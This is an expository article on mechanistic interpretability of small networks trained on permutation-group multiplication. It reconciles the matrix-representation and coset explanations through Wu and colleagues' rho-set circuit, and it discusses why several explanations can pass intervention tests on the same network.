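# How Wu, Jaburi, Drori and Gross reconciled two explanations of networks that learn group multiplication

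## The multiplication task and the 2023 account based on matrix representations

Small neural networks can learn to multiply the elements of a finite group, for example the 120 ways of reordering five objects. Two teams analyzed networks with the same architecture, trained on the same task, and reached different conclusions about the algorithm the networks use. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) concluded that the networks turn group elements into matrices and multiply the matrices. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2024) concluded that the networks sort group elements into subsets called cosets. Later in 2024, *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues) described structure that both teams had missed and used it to reconcile the two accounts.

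All three teams work in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out a trained network's algorithm from its weights. In this field, a circuit is the part of a network that carries out a particular behaviour. Networks of practical interest are usually far too large for anyone to check a proposed circuit against every possible input. Group multiplication is easier to study because there are few possible inputs and mathematicians have understood the task for over a century.

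### Groups, cosets and representations

A group is a set with an associative multiplication, an identity element and an inverse for every element. For example, the six symmetries of an equilateral triangle form a group called S3. With the corners numbered 1, 2 and 3, the identity e leaves every corner where it is. The rotation r sends corner 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1, and r² is the same rotation done twice. The reflections s₁, s₂ and s₃ each leave the corner with the same number in place and swap the other two. The product xy means doing y first and then x. The order matters, since rs₁ = s₃ but s₁r = s₂. Every permutation of the corners occurs exactly once among the six symmetries, so S3 is also the group of permutations of three objects.

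A subgroup is a subset that is itself a group, such as {e, s₁} or the rotations {e, r, r²}. Multiplying every element of a subgroup by one fixed element gives a coset, which is a left coset if the fixed element is on the left and a right coset if it is on the right. The left cosets of {e, s₁} are {e, s₁}, {r, s₃} and {r², s₂}. Both members of a left coset send corner 1 to the same position, which differs from coset to coset. The right cosets are {e, s₁}, {r, s₂} and {r², s₃}, and both members of a right coset bring the same corner to position 1. The subgroup of rotations has the same left and right cosets, which are the set of rotations and the set of reflections.

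A representation ρ assigns each group element a matrix so that matrix multiplication matches group multiplication: ρ(xy) = ρ(x)ρ(y). If the triangle's centre is at the origin of the plane, with corner 1 at (1, 0) and the other two at (−1/2, √3/2) and (−1/2, −√3/2), each symmetry is a 2×2 matrix. The reflection s₁ keeps the first coordinate and flips the sign of the second. Each of the six matrices permutes the three corner vectors.

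This representation is irreducible (an irrep for short), meaning that it does not split into smaller ones, because no line through the origin stays in place under all six matrices. The 3×3 matrices that reorder three coordinates form a reducible representation of the same group, because they all fix the vector (1, 1, 1). Removing that direction leaves the two-dimensional irrep of the triangle. S3 also has two one-dimensional irreps. The trivial irrep sends every element to 1, and the sign irrep sends rotations to 1 and reflections to −1. The character of a representation is the function that sends each group element to the trace of its matrix, which is the sum of the diagonal entries.

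| Elements of S3 | Trivial character | Sign character | Character of the 2-dimensional irrep |
|---|---|---|---|
| e | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| r, r² | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| s₁, s₂, s₃ | 1 | −1 | 0 |

### The network and its task

The main experiments use S5, the group of permutations of five objects. It has 120 elements, so its multiplication table has 120² = 14,400 entries. The network receives two elements a and b and assigns a score, called a logit, to each of the 120 candidate answers c. The candidate with the highest logit is the network's answer.

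Chughtai and colleagues used an embedding for each input, one hidden layer of 128 units and an output layer. Nothing nonlinear happens between the embeddings and the hidden layer, so the two steps collapse into a single lookup table, and Wu and colleagues write the whole network as one sum over hidden units:

logit(c | a, b) = bias(c) + Σᵢ Uᵢ(c) · ReLU( Lᵢ(a) + Rᵢ(b) )

ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each hidden unit, or neuron, consists of three lists of 120 numbers: left weights L, right weights R and output weights U. Each list is a function on the group, so one can ask whether a neuron's weights come from an irrep or are constant on cosets. The formula combines information about a and b only in the sum inside the ReLU.

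Chughtai and colleagues trained the networks on 40% of the table for 250,000 passes through that data, using weight decay, a penalty that pulls weights towards zero. The networks "grok", meaning they generalise long after memorising the training data. In the main run, the network had memorised the training pairs after about 2,000 passes, but its loss on the unseen pairs dropped only between passes 87,000 and 120,000.

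### The algorithm: multiply matrices, then take a trace

Chughtai and colleagues named their proposed algorithm "group composition via representations". It has three steps for a given irrep ρ.

1. Look up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply them, which gives ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab).
3. For each candidate c, multiply by ρ(c⁻¹) and take the trace. The result, tr ρ(abc⁻¹), is the logit of c.

The correct product gets the highest score because a character is largest at the identity, and abc⁻¹ is the identity exactly when c = ab. In a group of n elements, every element raised to the power n gives the identity, so ρ(g)ⁿ is the identity matrix. Each eigenvalue of ρ(g) is therefore a complex number whose nth power is 1, and so lies on the unit circle. The trace of a d×d matrix is the sum of its d eigenvalues, so here it cannot exceed d, and it equals d only if every eigenvalue is 1. In that case ρ(g)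 is the identity matrix, because a matrix with some power equal to the identity can always be diagonalised. In the last column of the table for S3, the character is 2 at the identity and lower elsewhere.

The winner is unique if the irrep is faithful, meaning that different elements have different matrices. The sign irrep of S5 is not faithful. It gives 1 to permutations that take an even number of swaps and −1 to the rest, so 60 of the 120 candidates tie for first place.

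S5 has seven irreps, of dimensions 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6. The standard irrep, one of the two of dimension 4, is the counterpart of the triangle. It comes from the 5×5 matrices that reorder five coordinates, after removing the direction that they all fix. Its character at a permutation g equals the number of objects that g leaves in place, minus one. With this irrep, the third step therefore counts the objects that c and ab send to the same place, and subtracts one. The correct c scores 4, and no wrong candidate scores above 2, because two different permutations of five objects can agree on at most three of them.

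Nanda, Chan and others had already studied networks that learn addition modulo 113. They found that the networks compute sines and cosines of the inputs at a few frequencies, then combine them using trigonometric identities. Addition modulo 113 is multiplication in a group of 113 rotations. The matrix entries in its two-dimensional irreps are those sines and cosines, and the character of abc⁻¹ is 2cos(2πk(a+b−c)/113), where the whole number k sets the frequency. Chughtai and colleagues could therefore present this older, seemingly ad hoc algorithm as one case of a general method that works for every finite group.

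A network of this shape can do the first and third steps easily. The first is a lookup. The third is linear because the trace of a product of two matrices is a sum of products of their entries. If the hidden layer contains the entries of ρ(ab) and the output weights contain those of ρ(c⁻¹), the output layer can compute the trace as a weighted sum. The second step is harder because the network must multiply two quantities that both change with the input, and at that point it can only add and apply the ReLU.

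### Evidence from the main S5 network

Chughtai and colleagues first compared the network's outputs with the characters of the six nontrivial irreps. Across the about 1.7 million logits for all input pairs and candidates, the correlation was 0.767 with the standard character, 0.509 with the sign character, and zero with each of the others. Characters of different irreps are orthogonal, so their contributions add, and the standard and sign characters together explain 84.8% of the variance of the logits. Replacing the logits with this two-character approximation cut the test loss by 70%, which suggests that the remaining 15% did not help the network's performance.

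That network was a favourable case. When Chughtai and colleagues surveyed more networks, four S5 networks of this type had shares of 39%, 59%, 60% and 85%. They attributed the unexplained part to the ReLU, which in their view multiplies matrices only approximately and leaves extra terms, and they did not count the low shares against their account.

The weights fitted the account more closely. The table of input weights for the 120 elements could have had rank 120, but its rank was 17, the total number of matrix entries in the standard and sign irreps (4² + 1²). These two irreps accounted for almost all the variance in the input weights and 94% in the output weights. Seven neurons carried only the sign irrep, 119 carried only the standard irrep, and the other two never switched on.

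The team then used ablation, deleting parts of the network's internal activity and measuring how much the loss rose. The intact network had a loss of 2.38 × 10⁻⁶. Deleting the directions in the hidden layer that correspond to the standard irrep's ρ(ab) raised the loss to 7.55, which is worse than the 4.79 or so expected from guessing uniformly among the 120 candidates. Deleting the sign irrep's ρ(ab) raised it only to 0.0009. Deleting the directions for ρ(a) and ρ(b) had no effect, as expected if the output layer uses only the product. When the team replaced the neurons' own values with the exact entries of ρ(ab), the loss fell by 70%.

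One result fits this account less well. In the 119 standard neurons, ρ(ab) accounts for only 11.3% of the variance, while terms in ρ(a) alone account for 39.6%, terms in ρ(b) alone account for 37.1%, and about 12% matches none of the three. On the 2023 account, most of what these neurons compute is a by-product that the output weights ignore. The ablations support that reading, and the share of ρ(ab) was low in every group that the team examined. A ReLU also produces a small share even when the multiplication is perfect. For two signs s and t, each 1 or −1, ReLU(s + t) equals ½(1 + s + t + st), so the product accounts for only a third of a sign neuron's variance, which matches the 33.3% that Chughtai and colleagues measured.

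### How the ReLU was supposed to multiply

For the sign irrep, Chughtai and colleagues could follow the multiplication neuron by neuron. Let s be the sign of a and t the sign of b. The network has neurons that compute ReLU(s + t), ReLU(−s − t), ReLU(s − t) and ReLU(t − s), and the output weights add the first two and subtract the others:

ReLU(s + t) + ReLU(−s − t) − ReLU(s − t) − ReLU(t − s) = 2st

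If both signs are 1, the first term is 2 and the rest are zero. If s is 1 and t is −1, only the third term is nonzero and the total is −2. Four neurons therefore compute the product exactly. This works because each input has only two possible values, which makes the operation closer to checking whether the signs match than to general multiplication.

Chughtai and colleagues had no such derivation for the standard irrep, which accounts for 119 of the 128 neurons. They expected higher-dimensional products to work in a similar way, and they gave a formula that multiplies two numbers drawn from −1, 0 and 1 with four ReLUs. But the formula needs a constant inside each ReLU, and the main network's hidden layer had no bias term to supply one. Multiplying two 4×4 matrices entry by entry would also take 64 products of numbers, or 256 neurons at four ReLUs each, about twice as many as the network had.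 Chughtai and colleagues supposed that the network used a more efficient scheme, but they did not identify one.

Finding ρ(ab) in the hidden layer does not show how the network computes it. Because the output layer is linear, once the logits are close to tr ρ(abc⁻¹), some weighted sum of the neurons must be close to each entry of ρ(ab), whatever the underlying computation. The ablations show that the network depends on these directions, but not how it produces the values along them. Wu and colleagues later made the same objection, writing that the 2023 account had left the ReLU step a "black box".

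### Which irreps the networks learn

In the 2023 study, Chughtai and colleagues looked beyond S5 to test the universality hypothesis, the idea that different networks trained on similar tasks learn the same internal features and circuits. If it holds, we can learn about many networks by carefully studying one small one. They trained two architectures, the one above and a small transformer, on seven groups with four random seeds each, and reported that every network used their algorithm. But which irreps the networks used, and how many, varied from seed to seed. They called this weak universality, meaning that all the networks learn circuits from one family, but which ones they learn is more or less arbitrary.

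Fifty further runs on S5 showed that the choice was not entirely arbitrary. The networks learned the sign and standard irreps most often. They learned the two five-dimensional irreps and the other four-dimensional one, called sign-standard, less often, all three at about the same rate. They never learned the six-dimensional irrep. Sign-standard is the standard irrep with every matrix multiplied by the sign of its permutation. Chughtai and colleagues had guessed that networks would prefer simple irreps, with simplicity measured by dimension. If that were right, the networks would have learned the standard and sign-standard irreps equally often, and would not have learned the five-dimensional ones at all.

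The preference is odder still because sign-standard works better. With the standard irrep, the correct answer scores 4 and the nearest wrong answers, those for which abc⁻¹ is a single swap, score 2. With sign-standard, the correct answer still scores 4, but a swap scores −2 and no wrong answer scores above 1. Weights of the same size therefore give a wider margin, and Chughtai and colleagues noted that sign-standard performs better for a fixed weight norm. They suggested that a more meaningful measure of complexity might exist, and Wu and colleagues supplied one in 2024.

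In an appendix to the 2023 paper, Chughtai and colleagues reported another unexplained pattern. They had plotted the input embeddings in two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that places similar vectors close together. The 120 permutations fell into clusters that were the cosets of a 12-element subgroup. Other runs gave other subgroups. They wrote that the randomness in t-SNE made it hard to say whether the clusters meant anything.

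## The rival account based on cosets, and interventions that could not decide the matter

The clusters in Chughtai and colleagues' t-SNE plots probably reflect cosets. Stander and colleagues trained the same kind of network and looked at the values that reach individual neurons before the ReLU. In one run, the values reaching neuron 115 were nearly constant on each coset of a 20-element subgroup of S5. Almost every other neuron had the same property for some subgroup. They concluded that the network detects which cosets a and b belong to and uses that to rule out wrong answers, rather than multiplying matrices.

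### A neuron that tests one fact about the product

A permutation in S5 moves five objects among five places. To tell whether ab, in which b acts first, moves object 5 to place 1, we need to know only the place b moves object 5 to and the place whose object a then moves to place 1. The answer is yes if and only if these are the same place.

As with the triangle, both are facts about cosets. Let H₅ be the subgroup of the 24 permutations that leave object 5 where it is, and H₁ the corresponding subgroup for object 1. The left coset of H₅ that contains b determines where b moves object 5, and the right coset of H₁ that contains a determines the place from which a fills place 1. Stander and colleagues illustrate their circuit with a neuron whose input weights depend only on these cosets:

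| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left weight if a fills place 1 from this place | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Right weight if b moves object 5 to this place | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

If a fills place 1 from place i and b moves object 5 to place j, the two weights add up to 2(j − i). The sum is zero exactly when i = j, which is when ab moves object 5 to place 1. (Stander and colleagues write a permutation as the list of objects in places 1 to 5, so in their notation these are the products that send 1 to 5.)

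There are 25 combinations of i and j. The sum is zero for five of them, positive for ten and negative for ten, and the ReLU turns the negative sums into zeros. If the neuron fires, object 5 is not in place 1, but if it doesn't fire, object 5 may or may not be there. A second neuron with all the signs reversed fires for the ten combinations whose sums were negative. Together the two give 2|j − i|, which is zero if object 5 is in place 1 and between 2 and 8 if it is not. More neurons, with other values on the same cosets, can bring this closer to an on/off signal.

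The output weights are lower for the candidates that move object 5 to place 1, so when the neurons fire, those candidates' scores drop relative to the rest.

### From 25 tests to one permutation

The network can run such a test for each of the 25 pairings of an object with a place. A candidate c moves each object to one place, so five of the tests apply to it. If c is the correct product, none of the five fires. If c is wrong, it sends at least two objects to different places than ab does, so at least two of the tests fire and lower its score. The correct candidate therefore gets the highest score.

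If every test were all-or-nothing and worth one point, the score of c would be the number of objects that c and ab send to the same place, minus five. The trace in the 2023 algorithm, with the standard irrep, is that number minus one. The two algorithms would then produce the same logits up to a constant, so nobody could use the network's outputs to tell them apart.

The two accounts are also nearly the same for the sign neurons. The even permutations form a subgroup with two cosets, and the cosets of a and b determine the coset of ab, just as the parities of two integers determine the parity of their sum. The only other subgroups of S5 with this property are the trivial one and S5 itself, so for the others the circuit needs pairs such as H₁ and H₅. The subgroups in each pair are conjugate, meaning that relabelling the objects turns one into the other. Every network that Stander and colleagues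 trained had at least two sign neurons and at least a few neurons for subgroups that fix one object. Many also had neurons for other subgroups.

### How many neurons fit

Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on S5 and 100 on S6, the group of permutations of six objects. To measure how well a neuron fits a subgroup, they added up the variance of the neuron's input within each coset and divided the sum by the input's variance over the whole group. A score of zero means the input is constant on every coset. For a subgroup with five cosets, a score of 1 means the cosets account for 80% of the variance. S5 has 156 subgroups and S6 has 1,455, few enough that they could try them all and keep the lowest score for each neuron.

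More than 99.2% of the neurons scored below 1, most of them far below. Neuron 115's score for its 20-element subgroup fell from 2.96 after 100,000 training steps to less than 0.00001 after 130,000. In a typical network, the scores fell sharply as the loss on unseen pairs approached its final low value.

The team then removed every neuron that scored 1 or more. Accuracy did not change in 126 of the 128 S5 networks and fell to 99% and 98% in the other two. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because fewer than one neuron in a hundred scored that high, or about one per network. A lower cutoff gives a better test. In the median S5 network, 24 of the 128 neurons scored 0.00001 or more. When the team removed every neuron at or above this cutoff, at least three quarters of the networks still had perfect accuracy.

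These results establish that the neurons are constant on cosets and that the networks need little else. They are less informative about how the neurons combine, and Wu and colleagues listed gaps in the account. Many choices of weights sum to zero whenever the product is in the right coset, and some of them are useless. In the neuron above, replacing the left weights with 4, 4, 4, −4, −4 and the right weights with their negatives would still give a sum of zero for the five correct combinations, but also for eight wrong ones. The account also requires only that the output weights be lower on one coset than elsewhere, and it omits the output bias, which Wu and colleagues found to be large. They showed that a coset circuit reaches perfect accuracy under extra assumptions, such as a bias of zero and equal output weights for all candidates outside a neuron's coset. The networks they examined did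 not match these assumptions closely.

### The case against matrix multiplication

Stander and colleagues argued that most of the 2023 evidence fits cosets equally well, and reported that they could not reproduce the rest. They found no sign that the input weights store the matrices of an irrep or that the hidden layer multiplies them, except for the sign irrep, whose matrices are single numbers. Like Chughtai and colleagues, they found that the weights concentrate on a few irreps, but they saw this as a by-product of the coset structure.

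They explained the correlation between logits and characters in the same way. They argued that the network in effect counts the cosets that c and ab share, and proved that for subgroups such as H₁ this count involves only the standard and trivial irreps. The correlation therefore does not favor either the matrix multiplication account or the coset account.

Stander and colleagues also argued that the two accounts cannot be restatements of each other, because subgroups and irreps do not match one to one. S5 has 156 subgroups but only seven irreps. Neurons for one ten-element subgroup, the symmetries of a pentagon, concentrated on one of the two five-dimensional irreps in some runs and on the other in different runs. Under the 2023 account, these would be two circuits, although in Stander and colleagues' view they behave identically. The mismatch is also a problem for the coset account. The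 indicator functions of most subgroups spread over several irreps, yet each neuron concentrated on one, and Stander and colleagues wrote that they could not explain this.

Stander and colleagues also argued from the output weights that the network treats cosets, not irreps, as its units. The output weights of neurons that test for the same coset had an average correlation of 0.81, while those of neurons for different subgroups in the same conjugate family had an average correlation of about zero. But the standard irrep has 16 independent matrix entries, so two neurons that use different combinations of them can easily be uncorrelated. The high correlation within cosets is stronger evidence, because the 2023 account gives no reason to expect it.

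Stander and colleagues wrote that even for a task this simple, it is "incredibly difficult to do interpretability research and be confident about one's conclusions". Several theories can fit the same observations, so they tested theirs by changing the networks and checking whether the networks failed as the theory predicted.

### The interventions and their repetition modulo 53

Stander and colleagues derived each intervention from the coset circuit. One embedding carries information about right cosets and the other about left cosets, so swapping the left and right embeddings should ruin the network. Flipping the sign of one embedding should also ruin it, because the matching weights no longer cancel, but flipping both should do no harm, since sums that were zero stay zero. Replacing the ReLU with the absolute value should improve the network, because each neuron can then respond to both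 positive and negative sums. Noise that pushes the sums above zero should hurt more than noise that pushes them below, because the ReLU sets small negative values to zero.

All the predictions came true. Wu and colleagues then ran the same interventions on 128 networks trained on addition modulo 53. The size of a subgroup must divide the size of the group, and 53 is prime, so this group's only subgroups are the identity alone and the whole group. A network therefore cannot sort the group's elements into useful cosets. Wu and colleagues cited Yip, Agrawal and Gross (2024), who had found that such networks use a different algorithm, in which the sum over neurons approximates an integral.

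| Intervention | S5: accuracy | S5: loss | Modulo 53: accuracy | Modulo 53: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 0.000002 | 99.55% | 0.071 |
| Swap the embeddings | 1% | 4.76 | 3.85% | 4.15 |
| Flip the left sign only | 0% | 22.39 | 0% | 17.2 |
| Flip both signs | 100% | 0.000002 | 99.69% | 0.066 |
| Absolute value instead of ReLU | 100% | 4 × 10⁻¹³ | 99.88% | 0.0045 |
| Noise with mean 1 | 88% | 0.029 | 49.80% | 1.79 |
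| Noise with mean −1 | 98% | 0.0021 | 83.17% | 0.78 |

The modular networks had a higher loss before any intervention because Wu and colleagues trained them for fewer steps. But every intervention had the same kind of effect on both groups.

A test result supports an explanation only to the extent that the result would have been less likely if the explanation were false. The interventions gave the same results on networks for which the coset explanation is false. They were worth running because a failure would have counted heavily against the coset circuit, but passing them does little to favour it over other explanations.

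The 2023 account does no worse on these tests, at least where it is complete. Its four-neuron formula for multiplying two signs s and t gives 2st. Flipping one sign reverses the output, while flipping both leaves it unchanged. With absolute values the formula gives 4st, and doubling the logits of an accurate network lowers its loss. This would explain the improvement with the absolute value, which Stander and colleagues considered strange and wrote was not predicted by the matrix algorithm.

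### Are cyclic groups a clean control?

Wu and colleagues' reply depends on the modular networks not using anything like cosets. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, give a reason to doubt this. They studied networks in which each neuron's input weights follow a cosine wave of some frequency f around the cycle of numbers. For addition modulo 66 and f = 11, the wave depends only on the remainder after division by 6, so the weights are constant on true cosets such as 0, 6, 12, ..., 60. There are no such cosets modulo 67, but the wave still changes very little from 0 to 6 to 12. McCracken and colleagues call such a run of numbers an approximate coset, and they proved that first-layer neurons with these weights fire only on approximate cosets.

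McCracken and colleagues found no meaningful difference between neurons whose frequency gave exact cosets and other neurons, although networks trained modulo 66 preferred the exact ones. They concluded that cyclic and permutation groups lead to the same kind of circuit, and conjectured that this holds for all groups. Their conclusion about permutation groups rests on Stander and colleagues' results, which they took as a refutation of the 2023 algorithm. They did not cite Wu and colleagues' reply, and they tested no groups between the cyclic and permutation extremes.

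If they are right, the networks modulo 53 are related to the S5 networks, and it is less surprising that the interventions affected both alike. But the reply still holds against the circuit that Stander and colleagues described, which needs the two weights to cancel when, and only when, the product is in a particular coset. In a modular network the sum of the weights is cos u + cos v = 2 cos((u + v)/2) cos((u − v)/2), where u and v are the positions of a and b on the wave. The sum is zero for certain values of u + v, which encodes the answer, but also whenever u and v are half a turn apart, whatever the answer is. A definition broad enough to cover this case drops the requirement that the interventions were meant to test. The interventions might then support a wide family of circuits, but they could not show that the S5 networks use the coset version.

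### When several explanations pass

Intervention tests have the same weakness elsewhere. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough to check every possible circuit, and they found 85 subnetworks that computed XOR perfectly. Each could be read as a set of logic gates in 536 consistent ways on average. They also tested two different algorithms by changing the network's internal states and checking whether the output changed as each algorithm predicted. Both passed perfectly, with a total of 159 ways to map them onto the neurons. These totals overstate the number of rival algorithms, because Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two explanations. But the experiment still shows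 directly that two different algorithms can pass an intervention test perfectly on the same network.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves more generally that, under weak assumptions, any network matches any algorithm perfectly if researchers may use arbitrarily complicated mappings between the network's internal states and the algorithm's variables. Stander and colleagues are less exposed to this problem because they worked out the effects of their interventions from specific weights and did not search for a mapping that fits. Their difficulty was that the predicted effects were not specific to cosets.

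In language models, researchers usually look for a small subnetwork that reproduces a behaviour, and here too there is often more than one. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several subnetworks with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) ran one software library on one task in the 2019 language model GPT-2 small, using thousands of defensible combinations of settings. The explanations disagreed in 73.2% of pairs. The most common one placed the behaviour mainly in the early layers, and the second most common placed it in the late layers.

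However, explanations that look different may describe the same computation. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five language models, using common words for some circuits and rare words for others. The circuits differed in structure, but connections found with one kind of word also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. Makou and colleagues concluded that a difference in structure does not prove a difference in mechanism. In the dispute over S5, the two teams were even describing the same neurons. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) treats the coset account as an alternative construction to the one based on irreps, and credits Wu and colleagues with unifying the two.

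## The 2024 circuit that joins the two accounts

Chughtai and colleagues had found that each neuron's weights come from a single irrep, and Stander and colleagues had found that those weights are constant on cosets. Both findings hold, but neither team had worked out which weights a neuron has within its irrep, or how neurons with different weights combine. Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks of the same design on S5 and found enough additional structure in the weights to describe a complete circuit, including the ReLU step that the 2023 account left unexplained.

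### Structure in the weights

From here on, x and y are the two inputs and z is the candidate answer, because a and b will stand for vectors. If a neuron's weights come from one irrep ρ of dimension d, its left weights are L(x) = tr(ρ(x)A), where A is a d×d matrix of coefficients. The right and output weights have coefficient matrices B and C. The standard irrep of S5 has dimension 4, so the three matrices hold 48 numbers per neuron.

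Wu and colleagues recovered the matrices by linear regression. C was close to a positive multiple of BA, a relation they had guessed from earlier work on modular addition. All three matrices had rank one, which means that each is a column vector times a row vector. Up to scale, the weights of a neuron reduce to

L(x) = b · ρ(x)a,  R(y) = −a · ρ(y)b′,  U(z) = −b · ρ(z)b′

The left and right weights share the vector a, which is nearly the same in all neurons that use a given irrep. The vectors b and b′ differ from neuron to neuron, but a clustering algorithm sorted them into a few tight clusters. The matrices of ρ permute the centres of these clusters. Wu and colleagues call a set of vectors with this property a ρ-set. The three corners of the triangle are a ρ-set for the two-dimensional irrep of S3. The standard irrep of S5 has a ρ-set of five vectors, one per object, evenly spaced on a sphere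 in four dimensions.

The neurons cover every pair (b, b′) from the ρ-set, so a circuit built on five vectors needs at least 25 neurons. Several neurons may share a pair, but the combined strength of the neurons assigned to each pair is the same. This description fits roughly half of the 100 networks. In those networks, replacing all weights with the exact values the description prescribes always lowered the loss.

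### From a double sum to one group element

Adding up the neurons gives the circuit's score for z, with the sum running over all pairs (b, b′):

score(z | x, y) = −Σ (b · ρ(z)b′) ReLU( b · ρ(x)a − a · ρ(y)b′ )

The matrices of ρ preserve dot products, so a matrix can move to the other side of a dot product if we invert it. Let p = ρ(x⁻¹)b and q = ρ(y)b′. Then:

- b · ρ(x)a = a · p
- a · ρ(y)b′ = a · q
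- b · ρ(z)b′ = ρ(x)p · ρ(z)ρ(y⁻¹)q = p · ρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹)q

Since ρ permutes the ρ-set, p and q run through all its pairs just as b and b′ do. The score becomes

score(z | x, y) = −Σ (p · ρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹)q) ReLU( a · (p − q) )

The inputs and the candidate now appear only in the combination x⁻¹zy⁻¹, which is the identity exactly when z = xy. Wu and colleagues call such a function bi-equivariant. Changing an input only rearranges the scores among the candidates, so a circuit that gets one product right gets them all right. The architecture does not impose this property, and the derivation needs a shared vector a and equal strength for every pair. Without both, x and y would not drop out of the relabelled sum.

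The formula also suggests why the correct answer scores highest. When x⁻¹zy⁻¹ is the identity, the dot product in each term is p · q. This is largest when p = q, and the ReLU sets those terms to zero.

### A worked example with the triangle

The numbers below are illustrative and do not come from a trained network. Let a be a vector whose dot products with the triangle's corner vectors 1, 2 and 3 are 1, 0 and −1. We can think of these as the heights of the corners. The ReLU is nonzero only when p is higher than q, which is true for three of the nine pairs (p, q): (1, 2) and (2, 3), where the height difference is 1, and (1, 3), where it is 2.

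Two different corner vectors have a dot product of −½, and a corner vector has a dot product of 1 with itself. At the identity, all three surviving terms have a dot product of −½, so the score is ½ × (1 + 2 + 1) = 2. For any other symmetry g, a term falls by 1.5 times its difference in height whenever g moves q to p. The score is therefore 2 minus 1.5 times the total climb, which is the sum of the heights gained by the corners that g moves upwards.

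| x⁻¹zy⁻¹ | e | s₁ | s₃ | s₂ | r | r² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total climb | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Score | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Character of the irrep | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Wu and colleagues proved that for irreps such as the standard one, no candidate scores higher than the correct answer for any a, though their lemma does not rule out ties. If a points at corner 1, the heights are 1, −½ and −½. The reflection s₁ swaps corners 2 and 3, which are at the same height, so it scores as well as the identity. If the heights are all different, only the identity has the highest score, because any other permutation moves at least one corner upwards. For some other irreps, including sign-standard, they gave only the heuristic argument above.

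The last row of the table suggests another possible explanation for a result from 2023. The three reflections score 0.5, 0.5 and −1, which average to zero, their value in the character. The character captures the average score of each type of symmetry but misses the differences within a type. It accounts for 80% of the variance in this example, and for about 53% in a similar circuit for S5 with five evenly spaced heights. Chughtai and colleagues had found shares as low as 39% and attributed them to imperfect matrix multiplication, but an exact ρ-set circuit would also produce shares well below 100%.

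### The absolute value and the sign circuit

The example also shows why the networks improve when an absolute value replaces the ReLU. ReLU(t) equals ½t + ½|t|. The ½t terms cancel because they add climbs and subtract descents, and permuting the corners leaves the sum of their heights unchanged. They also cancel for any ρ-set of a nontrivial irrep ρ. Every matrix of ρ leaves the sum of the set's vectors unchanged, and only the zero vector has this property, so the sum is zero. Only the ½|t| terms affect the scores, so switching to the absolute value doubles the scores and lowers an accurate network's loss, as with the 2023 sign formula.

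The sign irrep has a cheaper circuit. Writing s for the sign of a permutation, Wu and colleagues give it as

s(z) − s(z) ReLU( s(x) − s(y) ) − s(z) ReLU( s(y) − s(x) ) = s(x⁻¹zy⁻¹)

The two ReLUs add up to |s(x) − s(y)|, which equals 1 − s(x)s(y), and the leading s(z) cancels the unwanted part. The output bias supplies this s(z), so two neurons are enough. This explains the purpose of the large output bias, which the coset account had left out. The four-neuron formula from 2023 needs no bias, and trained networks can mix the two versions. With the absolute value, the sign circuit's score does not exactly double, because the bias stays the same, but it still favours candidates of the right sign.

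### How the earlier accounts fit together

The coset neuron of Stander and colleagues is one term of the double sum. The input to the neuron for (b, b′) is zero if ρ(x⁻¹)b = ρ(y)b′, that is, if ρ(xy) moves b′ to b. In S5, if b is the vector for place 1 and b′ the vector for object 5, this is the neuron from their illustration, which tests whether xy moves object 5 to place 1. Its left weights are the heights of the five vectors. The ρ-set circuit also requires all 25 neurons to use the same heights and fixes their output weights.

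The circuit also produces a score from the matrix ρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹), much as Chughtai and colleagues had proposed. But the product of ρ(x) and ρ(y) appears only when we add up the neurons and relabel the sum. No group of neurons computes it and passes it on.

Wu and colleagues also worked out how the descriptions are related for a single list of weights, seen as a function on the group:

- It is irrep-sparse if it is a weighted sum of the matrix entries of one irrep.
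- It is coset-concentrated if it is constant on the left or right cosets of some subgroup larger than the identity alone.
- It is a projected ρ-set if it has the form a · ρ(g)b, where b belongs to a ρ-set and at least one group element other than the identity leaves b in place.

The final condition matters because every vector belongs to some ρ-set, namely the set of its images under all the matrices.

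A projected ρ-set is both irrep-sparse and constant on cosets, because a · ρ(g)b is a weighted sum of the entries of ρ(g) and is constant on the left cosets of the subgroup that leaves b in place. Neither property implies the other. The character of the standard irrep is irrep-sparse, but it reaches its maximum only at the identity, so it is not constant on the cosets of any subgroup with other elements. The function that is 1 on the permutations that leave object 5 in place and 0 elsewhere is constant on cosets, but its average is 1/5 rather than 0, so it mixes the trivial irrep with the standard one. Cosets alone therefore cannot explain why each neuron uses only one irrep, which Stander and colleagues had listed as a puzzle.

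Conversely, Wu and colleagues argue that a function with both properties must be a projected ρ-set. This needs a condition that their lemma omits: the subgroup must fix only one direction in the space on which the irrep acts. One counterexample is the function that counts how many of the objects 4 and 5 a permutation leaves in place, minus 2/5. It comes from the standard irrep alone and is constant on the left cosets of the six permutations that fix both objects, but its coefficient matrix has rank two, so it cannot have the form a · ρ(g)b. The equivalence does hold for larger subgroups, such as the 24 permutations that fix object 5, and whenever the coefficient matrix has rank one, as it does in the trained networks.

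For one list of weights, the ρ-set description does little more than combine the two earlier observations. But it also describes how the lists relate to each other, which the earlier accounts did not. A neuron's output weights follow from its input weights, all neurons for an irrep share the vector a, and together these neurons cover every pair. The derivation of bi-equivariance depends on these relations.

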